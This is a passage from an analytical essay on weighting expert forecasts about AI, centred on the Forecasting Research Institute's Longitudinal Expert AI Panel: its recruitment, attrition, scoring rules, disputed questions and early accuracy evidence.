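Both experts now believe 10%, so 10% is the right answer however they are weighted. Reweighting their old estimates captures only a small part of C's effect. The last row counts part of that effect twice. C raised the panel's estimate from 5.2% to 10%, a factor of 1.92, and the analyst applies that factor to 6.0%. But A's old estimate was higher than B's only because A already expected C. Giving A more weight therefore includes part of the rise that C causes, and the multiplication then adds the whole rise on top. The result is higher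 than either expert's estimate. The mistake is easy to make because studies such as McCaslin's give the factor by which each event would multiply a group's estimate.

Using new weights and new estimates together is sometimes right. Suppose A's estimate conditional on C is 20% and B's is still 10%. The 3:1 weights give 17.5%, compared with 15% for equal weights. Bayes' rule gives the same 17.5% if the analyst starts out trusting both experts equally and treats their answers as two rival accounts of the world, one of which predicted C better. The calculation works because both experts stated their conditional estimates before anyone knew whether C would happen.

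The combined estimate counts A's success twice if the analyst asks again after C happens and B has meanwhile moved towards A's estimate. Suppose B now says 15% instead of 10% because A was right about C. With weights of 3:1, the combined estimate becomes 18.75%, which reflects A's success both in B's new answer and in A's weight. Several seeds that record the same breakthrough make this double counting worse.

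The survey by Parry and colleagues shows both effects in real data. Its 77 participants forecast the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some of the novices had language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of those with models and 12% of the others would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Three months after the first survey, 65 participants returned, learned the results and estimated the outbreak risk again.

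| Median outbreak risk | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate | 0.18% | 0.10% |

Learning the results lowered the median for all participants by a third. Using only the most accurate participants' original answers would have lowered it by slightly more. The median of those participants' new answers was 0.10%, a third of the original estimate for all participants. That figure may count the trial twice, because participants also saw one another's forecasts before they answered again, and some may have moved towards those who turned out to be right. All 12 questions used to identify the 15 most accurate participants concerned the same trial, so one surprise about novices in a laboratory could have decided the ranking.

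The trial also provides a kind of AI seed that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lacked, one where AI did less than most forecasters expected. The virologists' median forecast for the group with models was 40%, the furthest from the result, and the superforecasters' was 16%, the closest.

To keep updating on C separate from weighting the experts, a designer can ask for P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) in the first sitting. When C resolves, the analyst replaces each expert's estimate with the matching conditional one and sets the weights using seeds unrelated to C. This loses some information, because the weights ignore who foresaw the event that mattered most. It may also be hard for AI, where many seeds that bear on the risk depend on the same progress in language models. An analyst with too few unrelated seeds can at least publish the combined estimate with and without the new weights.

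## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same group of people five or six questions about AI roughly every month. It announced the project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in November 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public completed at least one of the first three surveys.

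The institute changed several things after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Panelists work alone because debate in the tournament settled few disagreements. They answer each question once and must answer all or nearly all of them, which makes their scores easier to compare. The panel gets at least 60 questions a year, many with several resolution dates.

### Recruitment and pay

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed about 4,000 people in computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. About 7% of them completed a survey. People on the lists could also recommend others.

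Because so few accepted, those who did might hold unusual views. Of the experts in the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people first invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute reweights the answers so that the sample roughly matches the invitation list on these and other traits. This about doubles the weight of an employee of a leading AI company and cuts the weight of someone with ties to effective altruism by more than half. Murphy and colleagues report that reweighting leaves their main results unchanged.

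These weights are used to estimate what all the invited experts would have said, whereas performance weights are used to get closer to what will happen. An analyst who multiplied the two together would have to decide whether the result was meant to estimate the experts' views or the outcome.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half that, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. It designed the accuracy prizes so that answering a question never lowers a panelist's chance of winning, which removes a reason to skip hard questions.

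### Who came back

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number of respondents in the second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. The numbers for wave 3 can be calculated from the percentage losses that Murphy and colleagues report for each group.

| Group | Completed any of waves 1–3 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 60 |
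| AI industry | 76 | 57 | 54 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 59 |
| AI policy | 119 | 97 | 90 |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 263 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 983 |

The number of experts fell by at most 18% between the first two waves, not by 23% as Murphy and colleagues write. A 23% drop would imply about 360 experts in wave 1, but only 339 completed any survey. The 23% figure would fit all three groups combined.

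Superforecasters were the most likely to stay in the panel, as they had been in the XPT. By wave 3, 93% of those who had ever taken part were still answering, compared with 87% of the economists and 71% of the industry experts. The institute reports superforecasters separately and gives the four expert fields equal weight, so the uneven dropout has little effect on its published medians. But fewer people from AI companies will have complete scores.

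The institute reports that 264 of the experts and superforecasters who completed wave 8, in April and May 2026, had also completed wave 1. Even if all 60 superforecasters were among them, at least 60% of the wave 1 experts returned about nine months later. The XPT lost about half of its experts in four months. The panel's shorter sessions and payment for each survey may explain the difference, although nobody has tested this.

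Most respondents in these waves were therefore returning members. The scoring rules allow people to join late, but the published counts don't separate newcomers from returning members.

### Early answers as seeds for later ones

In wave 1, panelists forecast the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. The 2026 question can serve as a seed question for the 2031 one, and for questions the institute had not written at the time, such as wave 8's question about when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Panelists answered the wave 8 question after the 2026 date had passed.

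Repeated waves remove much of the wait for performance weights, because scores from earlier waves are already available when a new target question comes up. The analyst can then have current answers and weights at the same time, but panelists have to keep coming back.

The institute also plans to repeat some questions once a year. Wave 8 repeated one about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average expert's expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so changes in membership can't explain the rise. With accuracy scores, one could also check whether the better forecasters'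 expectations had changed differently from the others'.

For yes/no questions the institute uses the Brier score. For quantities, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the institute adds up a penalty for each:

penalty = τ · (x − q) if the outcome x is at or above the stated value q

penalty = (1 − τ) · (q − x) if x is below q,

where τ is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Lower is better, and panelists get their best expected score by stating their real percentiles. Unlike the Classical Model, which only counts the interval an outcome falls into, this score also depends on how far away the outcome was. One huge surprise could therefore dominate a panelist's record. The institute plans to standardise the scores across questions, and says that it often trims extreme values first.

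The percentiles would also fit the Classical Model, with a quarter of the outcomes expected to fall in each of the four intervals. But without a 5th and a 95th percentile, neither method can test how well a panelist judges unlikely outcomes, and the target questions about AI risk are mostly about unlikely outcomes.

To resolve a question, the institute first looks for published data. If there are none, it plans to ask the panelists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. It may also use reciprocal scoring or a similar method in later waves. In both cases, a forecast would count as accurate if it matched what other panelists thought.

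### A coding test with 15 problems

Wave 4 ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. In one question, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more.

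Suppose one panelist had given 10, 14 and 20 as percentiles for 2026, and another 20, 30 and 45. With a result of 33, the first has a total penalty of 5.75 + 9.5 + 9.75 = 25, and the second has 3.25 + 1.5 + 3 = 7.75. Both scores are provisional, because a better model may still come out this year.

That gap rests on only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post points out, so it would be a mistake to read much into it. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15, and the question counts the best result by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. I think AI progress probably did beat the forecast, but it's uncertain by how much.

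The institute writes that it looks forward to finding out who was most accurate on questions like this and what those people believe about other topics. Identifying the most accurate people will take many more outcomes than this one.

### A result that came out during the survey

Wave 8, which was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The highest value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the highest value by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

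Anyone who answered in the last four of the survey's 22 days could have known this figure. An answer of 3.1 hours would get the same score whether the panelist predicted in April that the record would double or copied the current record on 10 May. Some panelists might have known even earlier, since at least 20 of the industry experts in the first three waves worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

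As with the o3 announcement during the 2025 survey, the analyst can compare people only with others who answered on the same side of the date. Dropping the late answers would also work, but each person who answered late would have one fewer seed.

METR's measurements create two further problems for the question. In March 2026, before wave 8 opened, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). A similar correction later in the year would lower the Mythos figure from 3.1 hours to about 2.5. If no other model had done better by December, a forecast of 2.8 hours would change from too low to too high. The resolution rule needs to specify whether the first published value or the latest one counts.

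METR also warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours on the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is much shorter, but METR estimates both from the same fitted curve, so poor data on long tasks can affect either.

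This will matter more for another question in wave 8, which asked when a model will reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the 50% horizon stays about five times as long as the 80% horizon, a model that reaches 8 hours at 80% will have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. METR would need longer tasks to measure that, and the recorded date could depend on when those tasks are ready.

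### Disputed questions

In Wave 1, panelists read descriptions of a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match. The institute first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance that it would happen. In a comment on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that this was a predicted share of votes rather than the probability of the scenario. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario answers 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. The institute corrected the wording the same month.

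The correction fixes the report, but the question is still awkward to use as a seed. Its outcome depends on who remains on the panel in December 2030, and the institute has so far committed to surveys only until about the end of 2028. The wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence also depends on a panel vote, possibly decades from now.

Other questions could be interpreted in different ways. In wave 2, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people with high forecasts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly, while people with low forecasts tended to interpret it narrowly. Forecast accuracy on this question would then partly depend on who had guessed the judge's interpretation. In wave 3, panelists interpreted a question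 about AI in schools in opposite ways, and the institute left it out of the analysis.

The sharpest public criticism concerned wave 5, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. A blog post by the institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replied that the post had left out the superforecasters' reservations. The human baseline dates from 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the benchmark can only adjust for differences in difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data helps a great deal. New systems enter every two weeks, so one of them may eventually beat the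 human baseline by luck.

Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objections are reasonable. They count more against the headline than against using the question as a seed. A panelist who gave an early date because the test favours machines deserves credit for a sound forecast, but that forecast doesn't show that the panelist expects AI to match human judgement soon.

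The outcome may be close. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had drawn level with superforecasters on its questions. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "level" means statistically indistinguishable. Whether AI has beaten the baseline therefore depends on how the rule treats a small lead that could be due to chance.

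### Accuracy and long-term answers

As of early October 2026, the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel's experts or any forecasts weighted by accuracy. Murphy and colleagues say that the institute will identify the most accurate panelists, compare the groups, and show panelists their own records to see whether this improves their later forecasts. It will also test whether short-run accuracy correlates with particular beliefs about the long run. Once questions resolve in 2027 and 2030, the institute expects much more precise results than the XPT gave.

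For now, the only test of this kind concerns the public participants. The institute had earlier asked 832 of them 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as Meta's share price on 30 May 2025. Murphy and colleagues compared the participants' accuracy on those questions with their forecasts about AI. Less accurate participants expected faster progress on drug discovery, driverless taxis and the Millennium Prize Problems, and faster growth in AI's electricity use. More accurate participants expected higher investment in AI and more use of AI for companionship.

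All the correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.27, so accuracy accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in any forecast. When Murphy and colleagues split the sample in half by accuracy, the more accurate half expected significantly less progress in 28% of 68 forecasts and significantly more in 22%, with no significant difference in the rest. Chance alone would produce far fewer significant differences, so accuracy does seem to be linked to the forecasts, but not in a consistent direction. Weighting the public by these scores would raise some forecasts and lower others. Seeds about AI might give a clearer result, since skill at forecasting share prices and temperatures is weak evidence of how well someone understands AI.

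The panel has now also forecast AI risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

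The institute could already weight these estimates by panelists' scores on the wave 1 questions that resolved at the end of 2025. The weights would be rough because there are so few outcomes. If the early results resemble the one on LiveCodeBench Pro, the weights would also favour panelists who expect fast progress. That could raise or lower the 2%, depending on how worried those panelists are, which the institute can check in its own data.
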